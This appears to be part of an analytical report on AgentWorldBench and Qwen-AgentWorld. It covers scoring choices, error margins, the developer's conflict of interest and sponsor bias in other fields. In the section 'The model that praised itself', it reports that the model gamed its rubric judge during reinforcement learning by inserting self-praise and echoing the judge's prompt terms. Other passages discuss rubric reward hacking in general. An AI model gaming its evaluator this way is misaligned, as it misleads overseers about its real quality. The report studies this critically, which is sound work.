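The best weights depend on what the simulator is for. For coding agents, the average of the Terminal and software engineering scores is 63.1 for Qwen-AgentWorld, 61.6 for Opus 4.8, 61.0 for Opus 4.6 and 60.0 for GPT-5.4. For phone and desktop agents, the average of the Android and Desktop OS scores is 66.0 for Opus 4.6, 64.3 for GPT-5.4, and between 64.0 and 64.2 for Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-AgentWorld. A developer of phone agents who picked the model with the highest overall score would get one of the weaker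 of these five.

### Averaging over the dimensions

The average over the five dimensions hides at least as much as the average over domains. Suppose an agent edits a program and runs its 50 tests, and the real terminal reports that three of them failed. One model predicts a perfectly laid-out report in which all 50 pass. Another predicts the right three failures, but runs the lines together and leaves out the command prompt. A judge might mark them like this:

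| Dimension | Tidy but false | True but untidy |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 5 | 1 |
| Factuality | 1 | 5 |
| Consistency | 4 | 5 |
| Realism | 4 | 3 |
| Quality | 3 | 3 |
| Average mark | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Score out of 100 | 60 | 60 |

An agent that read the tidy prediction would stop working on a broken program. An agent that read the untidy one would know what to fix. The marks are invented, but real results show the same kind of difference. Long and colleagues published scores for each dimension when they tested GPT-5.6 Sol with an ordinary prompt:

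| Domain | Format | Factuality | Consistency | Realism | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 66.2 | 41.7 | 65.2 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
| Software engineering | 70.0 | 57.8 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Android | 94.2 | 47.9 | 55.9 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 62.8 |
| Web | 92.8 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 58.5 | 37.5 | 54.2 |

The averages for Terminal and Web are only 1.5 points apart. But the model formatted Web pages nearly perfectly and often got their contents wrong, while its Terminal output was less tidy and much more consistent with earlier turns. Without Format, the Terminal average would be 53.2 and the Web average 44.6. Format also does little to distinguish systems on Web, where all ten combinations of model and method that Long and colleagues tested scored between 90.9 and 94.1.

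On Terminal, Format does affect comparisons between models. With the same ordinary prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GPT-5.6 Sol there by 4.9 points. It led by 10.9 points on Format, which accounted for nearly half of the overall gap, and by 3.2 points on Factuality. For a developer who can fix the layout with a short program, the Factuality lead matters most.

Models tested on AgentWorldBench generally score lowest on Factuality, according to all three judges the Qwen team tried. The team also tracked the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld through 440 steps of reinforcement learning. Scores for Format and Quality reached 90% of their total improvement within 90 steps, while those for Consistency and Realism took about 250. Factuality had the largest relative gain, rising from 2.03 to 2.26 on the five-point scale, but was still the lowest at the end. A rising average early in training may therefore show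 mostly that a model has learned how outputs should look.

This makes one of the team's more striking results hard to interpret. The team trained a model to predict only Terminal observations, then tested it in the other text domains. Its Search score rose by 11.8 points, from 20.2 to 32.0. By comparison, the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained on all seven domains, beat its base model by 10.7 points. The team concludes that the training reinforced general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. That could be part of the explanation, but practice with terminals can't have taught the model many facts about the web. Some of the gain probably came from better layout, more suitable length or more careful reasoning. Scores for each dimension would show how much of the gain came from these improvements.

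The main results table has the same limitation, because it gives only the average of the five dimensions in each domain. A reader can't tell whether Qwen-AgentWorld beat GPT-5.4 by being right more often or by producing tidier output. A benchmark's builder already has the separate scores and can publish them without extra work.

### The rule-based ranking

The rule-based checks produce a different ranking. A model's score on these checks is the percentage it passes, averaged over the seven domains. The team ran them on 15 of the 16 models, leaving out Claude Opus 4.8, so the positions below are out of 15.

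| Model | Rubric score | Position | Rule-based score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 2 | 72.93 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 3 | 70.72 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.04 | 5 | 67.57 | 3 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.71 | 1 | 67.12 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.57 | 7 | 66.22 | 5 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 56.39 | 4 | 57.28 | 12 |

The Qwen team ranks the larger Qwen-AgentWorld second in the text of its paper, with a score of 67.12, but fourth in the table. The team also writes that the model beat all the other frontier models on the screen-based domains, but its scores on those domains average 71.8, compared with 72.5 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76.7 for GPT-5.4.

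The difference between third and fourth place means little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Qwen-AgentWorld by 0.45, and the lead nearly disappears if each kind of check has equal weight within every domain. Leaving out the controllability checks, which test obedience to added instructions instead of fidelity, moves Qwen-AgentWorld to third with 68.8. But GPT-5.4 (73.4) and Opus 4.6 (70.2) are still ahead, so neither change supports the claim that Qwen-AgentWorld ranks second.

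GPT-5.4 also beats Qwen-AgentWorld in 15 of the 20 results the team reports by domain and kind of check. Its overall lead of 5.8 points is more than 12 times its deficit on the rubric, although points on the two scales aren't equivalent.

The rubric and rule-based results diverge most for the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld. On the rubric it narrowly beats Claude Sonnet 4.6, a result the team highlights. On the rule-based checks it is ten points behind Sonnet and behind several models that it beat easily on the rubric. One possible reason is that the team used much the same rubric as the main reward in training, so the model may have learned what the judge scores highly as well as how environments behave. The checks also cover a narrower set of skills, and a small model may be worse at those in particular.

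The training helped by both measures. The larger model's rule-based score rose from 60.04 to 67.12 and the smaller one's from 48.21 to 57.28. The larger model improved most in software engineering, where it passed 57.1% of the checks that depend on an earlier change, up from 31.7%. This is good evidence of better state tracking, because a model can't pass such a check just by writing plausible output.

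Search is an exception, because training raised the larger model's rubric score from 30.81 to 37.82 but lowered its rule-based score from 63.50 to 58.95. The rule-based checks for Search cover only added instructions and consistency with earlier turns, and the model got slightly worse at both. It may have become better at predicting what search results contain but worse at following instructions about them.

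However, the drop is small enough that chance could explain it. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 395 Search checks, of which the model passed 17 fewer than it did before training. If the two versions gave different results on a fifth of the checks, chance would typically produce a net difference of about nine, so a drop of 17 suggests a real decline but doesn't establish one. The smaller model also improved on both measures in Search, which makes it less likely that the training generally harms instruction following.

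### Error margins

The benchmark's 2,170 cases are a sample of all the turns that agents might take, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of a result. If the interval for the difference between two models' scores includes zero, the data don't show which model is better.

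Long and colleagues used a method called the bootstrap to calculate such intervals for the gain from using Trace2Env instead of an ordinary prompt, both with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each domain, a program draws trajectories at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. It keeps all the cases from each trajectory together and calculates the average difference between the two systems. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 rounds.

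| Domain | Cases | Trajectories | Gain from Trace2Env | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 354 | 76 | 9.66 | 7.18 to 12.15 | 1.27 |
| Software engineering | 472 | 99 | 4.75 | 2.98 to 6.54 | 0.91 |
| Android | 200 | 92 | 2.30 | 0.02 to 4.63 | 1.18 |
| Web | 200 | 118 | 5.33 | 2.54 to 8.27 | 1.46 |

The last column is the width of each interval divided by 3.92, since a 95% interval covers 1.96 standard errors on each side.

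These figures allow a rough estimate for the lead of Qwen-AgentWorld over GPT-5.4. If chance errors in different domains are independent, the standard error of the difference in overall score is:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{7} \text{SE}_d^2}$$

The estimate assumes that these two models differ from case to case about as much as Trace2Env and the ordinary prompt did. It also assumes a standard error of 1.2 in each of the other three domains, which is about the average of the four known values. The sum under the square root is then about 10.3, and the standard error is:

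$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{10.3}}{7} \approx 0.46$$

This happens to equal the published lead. The 95% interval for the lead is 0.46 ± 0.90, or about −0.4 to 1.4, so the benchmark doesn't show which of the two models is better overall.

The true margin is probably wider. Trace2Env and the ordinary prompt both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so they should tend to do badly on the same cases. Two unrelated models would probably share fewer hard cases, so the gap between their scores would vary more from case to case. If it varied by a quarter more, the margin would be about 1.1.

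The estimate also leaves out some of the variation between runs. The models' outputs are partly random, and the judge may score the same text differently the second time. Long and colleagues report two scores for Trace2Env on the same 354 Terminal cases, 65.42 in their main results and 64.89 in a later comparison, presumably from separate runs. A change that size in one domain would move the overall score by less than 0.1, but similar changes in all seven could move it more. Running each model three times would show how much the scores vary.

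With a margin of error of about one point, the lead over GPT-5.4 is not distinguishable from zero, and neither is the smaller model's 0.35-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 0.91-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is borderline. The 2.1-point lead over Opus 4.8 is clear, provided its MCP score is sound. The improvements over the base models are also clear, at 4.0 points for the larger model and 8.7 for the smaller one.

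Some domain results are clearer than the overall result, even though they rest on fewer cases. Qwen-AgentWorld leads GPT-5.4 by 4.0 points in Terminal, where the margin of error is about 2.5, and by 2.2 points in software engineering, where it is about 1.8. The overall lead is smaller because GPT-5.4 did better in MCP, Web and Desktop OS. The evidence that Qwen-AgentWorld is better at simulating terminals is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ranks first overall.

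A larger benchmark could separate the top two, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many trajectories, because the margin shrinks with the square root of their number. Reducing it from 0.90 to 0.46 would take about 8,300 cases, with the extra ones drawn from new trajectories.

Calculating the intervals from the scores it already has would take the Qwen team far less work. It would need to compare the models case by case, because separate error margins for each model overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them when both answered the same cases. The calculation should also include only cases that have a score for both models, because the released program excludes any prediction the judge could not score, and two models' averages may therefore cover slightly different cases.

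### When one number is enough

An overall score works well for comparing models that differ by a lot. On AgentWorldBench, a developer can safely use it to cut the list of 16 candidates to five or six. It's also useful for following one model through training, as long as the cases, prompt and judge stay the same. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld beat its base model on the rubric in six of seven domains and was within 0.1 points of it in the other, MCP, so its higher overall score doesn't depend on how the domains are weighted.

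When making the final choice among models with close scores, a developer should set the weights according to the intended use before looking at the results. Otherwise it's easy to find weights that favour a preferred model, as the merged domains show. The developer should also set a minimum score for any domain in which a failure would ruin the simulation.

The score also leaves out cost. Long and colleagues estimate that one Terminal prediction costs about 4 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and an ordinary prompt, and 19 cents with Trace2Env. A simulated run of 20 turns would cost about $0.80 with the ordinary prompt and $3.70 with Trace2Env. A version of Trace2Env that looks up its records once, instead of searching them repeatedly, kept about 80% of the improvement for roughly 5 cents a prediction. The full version may be worth the money for a few hundred safety tests, but training an agent on 100,000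 simulated runs would cost about $370,000 with the full version and about $110,000 with the single-lookup version.

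## Judging a benchmark whose maker also made a ranked model

Alibaba's Qwen team chose the cases for AgentWorldBench, wrote its rubric, picked its judge and trained the model that came first, by 0.46 points. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it gave the team several ways to favour its own model, most of which require no dishonesty. It helps to distinguish deliberate rigging, small design choices made with one's own model in mind, and training the model towards what the benchmark measures.

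### How each could raise a score

Rigging means publishing a score the developer knows is misleading, for example after deleting the cases its model failed or giving rivals a broken prompt. There is no evidence that the Qwen team did this. It reported that its model ranked fifth on the screen-based domains and that GPT-5.4 beat it on the rule-based checks. Its published averages also contain errors in both directions, with one understating the winner's overall score and another overstating GPT-5.4's result on screens.

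Small choices are harder to detect. A benchmark builder has to decide which domains to include, how to weight them, which turns to keep and how strictly to mark them, and each decision usually has several defensible answers. One such decision can change which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked more than 55 models on different combinations of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, and found that any of six models could come first, depending on the combination.

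Suppose two simulators are equally good, but the difference between their scores varies randomly across defensible versions of a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A developer who tries four versions and publishes the most favourable will report a lead of about 0.5 points on average, because the largest of four random draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Qwen's lead is about that size. The assumed variation is realistic, since merging overlapping domains in AgentWorldBench moves the lead up or down by about 0.4 points.

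Nothing suggests that the Qwen team compared versions like this. But the same bias can arise without any comparison, because people who have spent months making a model good at terminals may come to think that terminals matter a lot.

Training towards the measure can raise a score even on a benchmark with no slant in its design. The developer trains its model to earn the same kind of marks that the benchmark will later give, and the model learns both to predict better and to please the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as a sum:

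$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's output, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the output's true quality and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or answers that include claims of their own correctness. Reward hacking occurs when training raises $B$ while true quality stays the same or falls.

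By the formula, the score gap between two ranked models is their gap in true quality plus their gap in $B$, apart from noise. Adding test cases averages out the noise but does not change $B$. A larger benchmark could therefore give a narrow error margin around a lead that comes entirely from bias.

### The rubric as training reward

Qwen-AgentWorld's last stage of training was reinforcement learning, using a pool of 92,308 examples. A judge model marked each prediction from 1 to 5 on the benchmark's own five dimensions, and the team multiplied the average mark by 5 to get a reward between 5 and 25. Some examples also had a rule-based check, worth 25 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The team combined the judge's marks and the checks in a ratio of 9 to 1.

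The benchmark converts the same average mark to a score of $25(\bar{m} - 1)$. If $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the rubric part of the reward, then for the same judge and the same prediction:

$$S = 5R_{\text{rubric}} - 25$$

So the main training reward and the benchmark score are the same quantity on different scales, and each extra point of rubric reward raises the benchmark score by five points.

The team doesn't spell out how it applied the 9-to-1 ratio. If it used a weighted sum for each prediction that had a check, the reward was:

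$$R = 0.9 \times 5\bar{m} + 0.1 \times 25v$$

where $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A prediction with an average mark of 4 would earn 20.5 if it passed its check and 18 if it failed. Three extra marks spread over the five dimensions would more than make up for the failure. The rubric therefore had far more influence than the checks on what the model learned.

This overlap favours Qwen-AgentWorld, because the rival models were presumably not trained on the rubric, though the size of the effect is unknown. Training on the rubric isn't improper in itself, and it would be the right approach if the rubric captured fidelity perfectly. But a model can also learn to exploit whatever the rubric leaves out, and a benchmark that uses the same rubric will not detect this.

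*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model trained on a rubric with the base model it started from. The trained model won when judged by the rubric, but the same class of strong judge models preferred the base model's answers when they compared the two without it. The rubric rewarded answers for including listed items, and training could raise that score while making the answers less precise, relevant or concise. A more capable judge reduced the problem but did not remove it, because even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly misses whatever the rubric leaves out.

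Qwen's rubric probably leaves less room for this, because its judge sees the real observation and its criteria include factuality and conciseness. But it has gaps. For phone, web and desktop screens, the prompt includes an instruction to give a low Quality mark if the prediction would lead an agent to take the wrong next action. The Terminal prompt has no such instruction, so a wrong port number lowers the mark by the same amount whether it would ruin the agent's task or make no difference to it.

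The shared rubric also makes the team's Terminal-only training experiment harder to interpret. The gains in the other three text domains appeared within the first 10 training steps, which is very little time to learn how environments behave in general. A model that quickly learned what the judge rewards would show the same pattern, because the judge scores every domain on the same five dimensions.

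The Qwen team has already built most of a test that could separate the two explanations. It tried an alternative reward in which a judge saw the real observation and chose the closer of two predictions, one from the model in training and one from its starting checkpoint. The team dropped this reward because the judge's preferences were unstable when both predictions were plausible. That instability is a serious problem for training but a much smaller one for evaluation, where random errors average out over 2,170 cases. The team could run the same comparison between its finished model and GPT-5.4 to see whether its model still leads without the rubric.

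### Which judge and which prompt

The shared rubric would give the Qwen team's model a larger advantage if the same judge model scored its outputs in both training and the benchmark. GPT-5.2 judges the benchmark, but neither the Qwen team's paper nor its model card names the training judge, so outsiders can't tell whether it was also GPT-5.2.

Qwen says on the smaller model's card that the training pipeline includes no outputs from external API services. Taken literally, this rules out marks from GPT-5.2, but the disclaimer may refer only to text that the model learned to imitate. Its scope is unclear because the team also collected runs by Claude Opus 4.6 in what it calls its "RL data pipeline", although it used them in a separate experiment on training agents.

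If the training judge was a different model, GPT-5.2's scores are a partial check on reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a full check. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family graded the model's answers. The researchers tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of rubric items that only the training judge accepted. If the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training judge. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

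The Qwen team evaluated its smaller model every 10 steps for 440 steps. Publishing both judges' scores at each evaluation would show whether they diverged during training. The published results show that GPT-5.2 scored both finished models above their base models, which is reassuring if GPT-5.2 played no part in their training. It is less reassuring if the training judge used the same prompts, because two judges with the same instructions may well reward the same tricks. The team describes the training and benchmark prompts in much the same terms, but doesn't say they were identical.

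The simulator's prompt also matters. The team produced 12 versions of the system prompt, ranging from about 30 to about 1,100 lines. An automated process revised each version over ten rounds to make "the world model" predict real trajectories more accurately, and people approved the results. The team then used one version for the first stage of training, ten for the next stage and the remaining one for the reinforcement learning that followed. It doesn't say which version the benchmark uses.

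If the benchmark uses the reinforcement-learning version, Qwen-AgentWorld, unlike its rivals, had processed that prompt many times before the test. Any of the 12 might also suit Qwen's model best if the process tuned them for that model.

An older experiment suggests that this kind of familiarity can raise scores substantially. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), researchers trained small models on benchmarks' training sets, and in some cases on the test prompts too. GPT-Neo-1.3B's score on Chinese-language questions rose from 24.18 to 48.62, although it had seen very little Chinese before. Another model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the test prompts as well, beat one with 65 billion on a reading test. Qwen's case is much milder because the team kept the training and test sources apart and deliberately varied the prompts. Familiarity probably still favours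 its model, but by an unknown and perhaps small amount.

### The model that praised itself

During reinforcement learning, the Qwen team saw its own model exploit the judge by adding self-praise to its predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. Both raised the model's scores without making its predictions closer to what the real environment would return.

The team took three countermeasures:

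- The rule-based checks gave the model a part of the reward that praise could not influence.
- The judge's prompt required deterministic content, such as the contents of a file written earlier in the session, to match the real output exactly, so praise there earned nothing.
- A program extracted the predicted observation before the judge saw it, so praise in the model's reasoning could not affect the marks.

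These measures are sensible, but each is incomplete. The checks made up only a tenth of the mix. Exact matching doesn't apply to content that only has to be plausible, such as progress messages from a package installation. Extracting the prediction removes any praise in the reasoning, but the team had found the praise in the predictions themselves.

The team doesn't report how often the praise appeared, how many points it was worth or how much of it remained in the finished model. Even a small remainder would matter at the top of the ranking, where the lead over GPT-5.4 equals one extra mark on one dimension in every 11 predictions. But praise may have raised GPT-5.2's marks less than the training judge's, and GPT-5.2's rubric penalises text that runs well beyond the real output. The smaller model's weights are public, so anyone can measure the effect there by deleting any praise from its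 predictions and having GPT-5.2 mark both versions.

The team deserves credit for being open about the episode. It also shows that reward hacking, previously a theoretical worry, happened with this model and this rubric.

### Other points of contact

The training data cover the same seven domains as the benchmark. This favours Qwen-AgentWorld over general-purpose models, although a model trained on terminals is better for a developer who needs to simulate them. The overlap is misleading only if readers take the score to measure skill at simulating environments in general. How much the overlap contributed is unknown, but the amount of training in each domain does not explain the pattern of gains. The larger model improved over its base by 2.4 points on Terminal, which supplied 37% of the reinforcement-learning examples, and by 7.0 points on Desktop, which supplied 6%.

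*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses correcting for unequal practice by training every model on the task before testing any of them. A tester could do this with open-weight rivals such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not with GPT-5.4 or the Claude models, whose weights are private. The choice of practice data can also change the result a lot. The paper's proposed method avoids this problem because it needs no training set.

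The in-house task set is in software engineering, the largest domain and one of the two in which Qwen-AgentWorld came first, but the team's abstract describes all the sources as established benchmarks. Tasks assembled inside a company may share tools and output formats with its training data even when the tasks are different, which would help its model. The team doesn't say how many of the domain's 472 cases are in-house, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even without the whole domain, Qwen-AgentWorld would still lead GPT-5.4 by 0.24 points, about half its current lead.

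Three Qwen models helped to record the screen-based trajectories. If Qwen agents behave like the agents in Qwen's training data, their actions would be easier for Qwen-AgentWorld to respond to. Its fifth place on the screen-based domains suggests that any such advantage was modest. Claude models chose every action in the text domains, and the familiarity of those actions may have helped the Claude simulators. If the team labelled each case with the agent that recorded it, it could measure both effects from its existing scores.

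Tuning the judge's prompts could have raised or lowered Qwen-AgentWorld's marks, and the size of each effect is unknown. The team revised the prompts until the judge was good at telling real observations from a world model's imitations, but doesn't say which world model it used. If it was an early version of Qwen-AgentWorld, the prompts would direct the judge towards that model's typical faults, which should lower its marks. But the same process also adjusted which content must match exactly and which only has to be plausible, and this may have loosened the requirements where Qwen's model fell short. If the team then trained the model with these prompts, it could also have learned to avoid the faults they describe.

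A smaller concern is temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The team ran every model in the comparison at 0.6, the temperature Qwen recommends for its own model. That setting is recommended for only some of the models compared. The effect is probably small, but the team doesn't report results at other temperatures.

### The developer's defence

The Qwen team has good answers to much of this. Real terminals, websites and phones produced the reference observations, so the team did not decide the right answers. It also kept the training and test sources separate. For the judge, it chose a competitor's model, GPT-5.2, which was the strictest of the three candidates and comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, the model that finished second. If judges favour models from their own company, that choice worked against Qwen.

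The team also made much of the benchmark open to inspection. It printed its judge prompts for all seven domains, although the prompts for screens refer to a scoring protocol in a separate message, which the paper doesn't reproduce. On the day of the launch, *开源！阿里甩出首个语言世界模型，能造智能体环境* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, listed the benchmark and the smaller model's weights as released. The larger model, which ranked first, was not on the list, so outsiders could not use the release to rerun it.

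The five Qwen models without world-model training are useful controls. If the cases or the judge favoured Qwen's style of writing, these models should have done well too, but the best of them came seventh. This is fairly strong evidence against a general bias towards Qwen models. It can't rule out that the world-model training was aimed at what the benchmark measures, because these five models didn't have that training.

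The team also published the rule-based results, even though GPT-5.4 beat its model under conditions that favored its model. Similar checks had supplied part of the model's training reward, and its training data included simulation instructions like those some of the checks test. GPT-5.4 is not known to have had such training. The team overstated its own position in the text, but it printed the table that lets readers correct this.

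Few other organisations could have built this benchmark. It required working environments in seven domains, access to some of the strongest agents and enough staff to run them together. Developers of world models are the most likely to have all this, and they have the most reason to build a benchmark. If the Qwen team had left the job to a neutral party, a benchmark this broad might not exist.

These points make rigging very unlikely and limit how far small choices could have tilted the result. They do much less to address the concern about the shared rubric. Real references, a rival's judge and open data all improve the test, but they can't show how much of a model's score comes from training for it.

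### The wording and the evidence

According to the abstract of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the model "significantly outperforms existing frontier models". The larger version leads GPT-5.4 by 0.46 points out of 100, which is not a large margin in the everyday sense. In statistics, "significantly" means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the team reports no test of this for the lead, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.4 points, which includes zero. The name Qwen-AgentWorld also covers a smaller model, which came fifth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.

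In its launch announcement for *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the team stayed closer to the results. It said the larger model had the highest overall simulation quality, ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matches the table. But it named the newest Claude model instead of the highest-scoring one, Opus 4.6, so a reader might think the nearest Claude model was 2.1 points behind when it was only 0.9 behind. The results support a plainer claim, that the larger model was about level with GPT-5.4 overall and better at simulating terminals and software engineering.

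Training raised the larger model's score by 3.97 points over its base, but some unknown share of that gain may come from fitting the rubric instead of predicting better. To show which of the team's claims depend most on the absence of bias, the table gives the share that would cancel each lead, assuming that the judge has no bias for or against the rivals.

| Rival | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B's lead | Share of the training gain that would cancel it |
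|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.91 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.12 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.14 | 104% |

The claim that training improved the models is well supported. Even if half the gain came from fitting the rubric, the larger model would still score about two points higher than its base, and the smaller one more than four. Both models also improved on the rule-based checks, and agents trained in Qwen-AgentWorld's simulations did better on separate tasks than agents trained with an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator. The Qwen team helped make one of the two task sets in that comparison, QwenClawBench, so the three-point advantage on the other, Claw-Eval, is the more independent figure.

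The claim that Qwen-AgentWorld was the best simulator tested is much weaker. It fails if as little as about an eighth of the training gain came from the model learning to raise the judge's scores without simulating better, which the team had already caught it doing.

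## How much developers' own comparisons favour their methods

One case can't show how much developers usually favour their own work. The most careful measurement comes from bioinformatics. Researchers in that field often publish a new data-processing method with a comparison in which it performs best, and other teams later repeat many of these comparisons in their own papers.

### Neutral comparisons

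*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) sets three conditions for a neutral comparison. The comparison's main purpose must be to compare methods, not to introduce a new one. Its authors should have no particular stake in any of the methods, and they should have sound reasons for their choice of methods, data sets and measures of success. A benchmark that a developer publishes alongside its own new model fails the first two conditions, however careful the developer is.

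The same researchers surveyed 55 papers on classification algorithms from 2010 to 2012. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that the new method did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

Developers' comparisons favour their own methods partly because teams rarely write up ideas that fail. But Boulesteix and colleagues also describe how bias can enter a single paper without any intent to mislead. Developers look for a bug when their new method gives a bad result, but tend to accept a bad result from a competitor's method. They also refine their method on the same data sets they later use to report results.

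New methods should be better on average, so an unbroken run of wins doesn't measure this bias. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, found a way to separate progress from bias. They studied methods for cleaning the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places on human DNA.

Suppose one paper introduces method B and reports that it beats method A. A later paper introduces method C and compares all three. Its authors want C to win, but they have no stake in whether B beats A, so their comparison of A and B is neutral. The researchers used only pairs that had been compared both in a paper introducing one of the two methods and in a neutral paper. If B is better than A, it should win in both kinds of paper.

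| Unit of comparison | Newer method ahead in the paper introducing it | Newer method ahead in neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs) | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate tests within papers (28 pairs) | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

Ties count as half a win. The newer methods won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so they were better on average, but they won much less consistently than in the papers that introduced them. Because nearly every new method won in its own paper, such a win is weak evidence of which methods are good. A reader who knows only that a new method beat an old one in its own paper can expect it to win about two in three neutral comparisons.

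These figures come from one narrow field, and Buchka and colleagues could not calculate error margins because the same methods and papers recur throughout the data. The person who read the results also knew which papers were introducing a method. Most importantly, the researchers recorded which method won but not by how much, so readers can't use the results to work out how many points to subtract from a developer's lead.

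### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has far more data on a related question, whether a trial's funding affects its results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 Cochrane review that pooled 75 studies of industry funding, covering more than 8,000 trials. Like earlier reviews, the Cochrane review found that industry funding affects results.

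*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives some idea of how much developers' comparisons might favour their own methods. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The odds of a favourable result were therefore about 2.9 times as high with industry funding alone (11.6 to 1, compared with 4 to 1). Both groups had some industry funding, so this doesn't show how sponsored trials differ from fully independent ones.

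Drug trials are a weak analogy for AI benchmarks. A company usually pays for a large trial only after smaller ones have gone well, so a high success rate partly reflects good selection of drugs. Many trials compare a treatment with a placebo, whereas a benchmark ranks a model against its strongest rivals. A benchmark's developer also writes the marking scheme, which gives it more control over scoring than a drug company has when the outcome is death. The evidence from medicine is a reason to expect results to favour whoever pays for them, but its numbers don't apply to AI.

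### Home and away results in AI

The closest AI counterpart to the bioinformatics study seems to be a blog post from a document-software company. *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium* (Omer, 2026) covers 13 public leaderboards for software that reads scanned pages and other documents. Ten included an entry from the benchmark's maker or sponsor. All ten entries finished in the top three, and seven came first.

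If a leaderboard listed 20 entries in random order, each would have only a 15% chance of placing in the top three. But a team that builds a document benchmark usually specialises in reading documents, so its model should do better than a random entry. To separate skill from the advantage of having built the benchmark, a reader needs to know how the same models scored on other benchmarks.

Omer gives two examples. HunyuanOCR, from the Chinese company Tencent, came first on a benchmark by Tencent researchers and 18th on another well-known benchmark, OmniDocBench. The model olmOCR 2 came third on its maker's benchmark and 21st of 22 on a separate test of reading tables. These cases are hand-picked, and the outside tests had different competing models and partly different tasks. A figure comparable to the one from bioinformatics would require taking each pair of models on a maker's benchmark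 and checking which did better on benchmarks by others.

Such a study would be hard to do for AI models in general. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Most of these benchmarks (63.2%) were used by only one developer, so rivals often have no published score to compare. It can also be unclear whether a developer was involved in making a benchmark. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score.

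When developers report scores on someone else's benchmark, the bias can be small. The research group Epoch AI ran leading models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and compared the results with published scores. None of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and these averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's. The 95% interval for that average difference is about −0.9 to 3.1 points, counting only the uncertainty in Epoch's runs.

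Developers have few choices to make on GPQA, because its questions and correct answers are fixed. Reported scores seem to be higher when developers have more choices. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looked at embedding models, which developers can run with many instructions, and found that most developers reported scores above the median for plausible prompts. This can happen if a developer simply reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development. A developer that also picks the tasks, the judge and the marking scheme has many more choices.

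### Publishing the best of several attempts

Developers can raise their scores by choosing which results to publish, even on a leaderboard they don't control. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model there and published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models.

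The benefit of picking the best version of a method grows with the number of versions tested and the spread of their scores, as it does when picking the most favourable version of a benchmark. The best of 20 versions scores about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.2. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, from a base of 1,200.

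LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation themselves. It put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

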